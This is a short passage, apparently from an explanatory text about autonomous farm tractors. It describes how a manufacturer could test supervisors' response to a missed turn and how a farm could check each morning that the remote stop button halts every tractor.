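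The farm has too few supervisors to test these assumptions by itself. The manufacturer could stage one missed turn on each of 59 farms, in fields without a ditch, and publish how long each supervisor took to respond. The farm can test the last step much more easily, by having the supervisor press the stop button from the office every morning while someone in the yard checks that each tractor stops.
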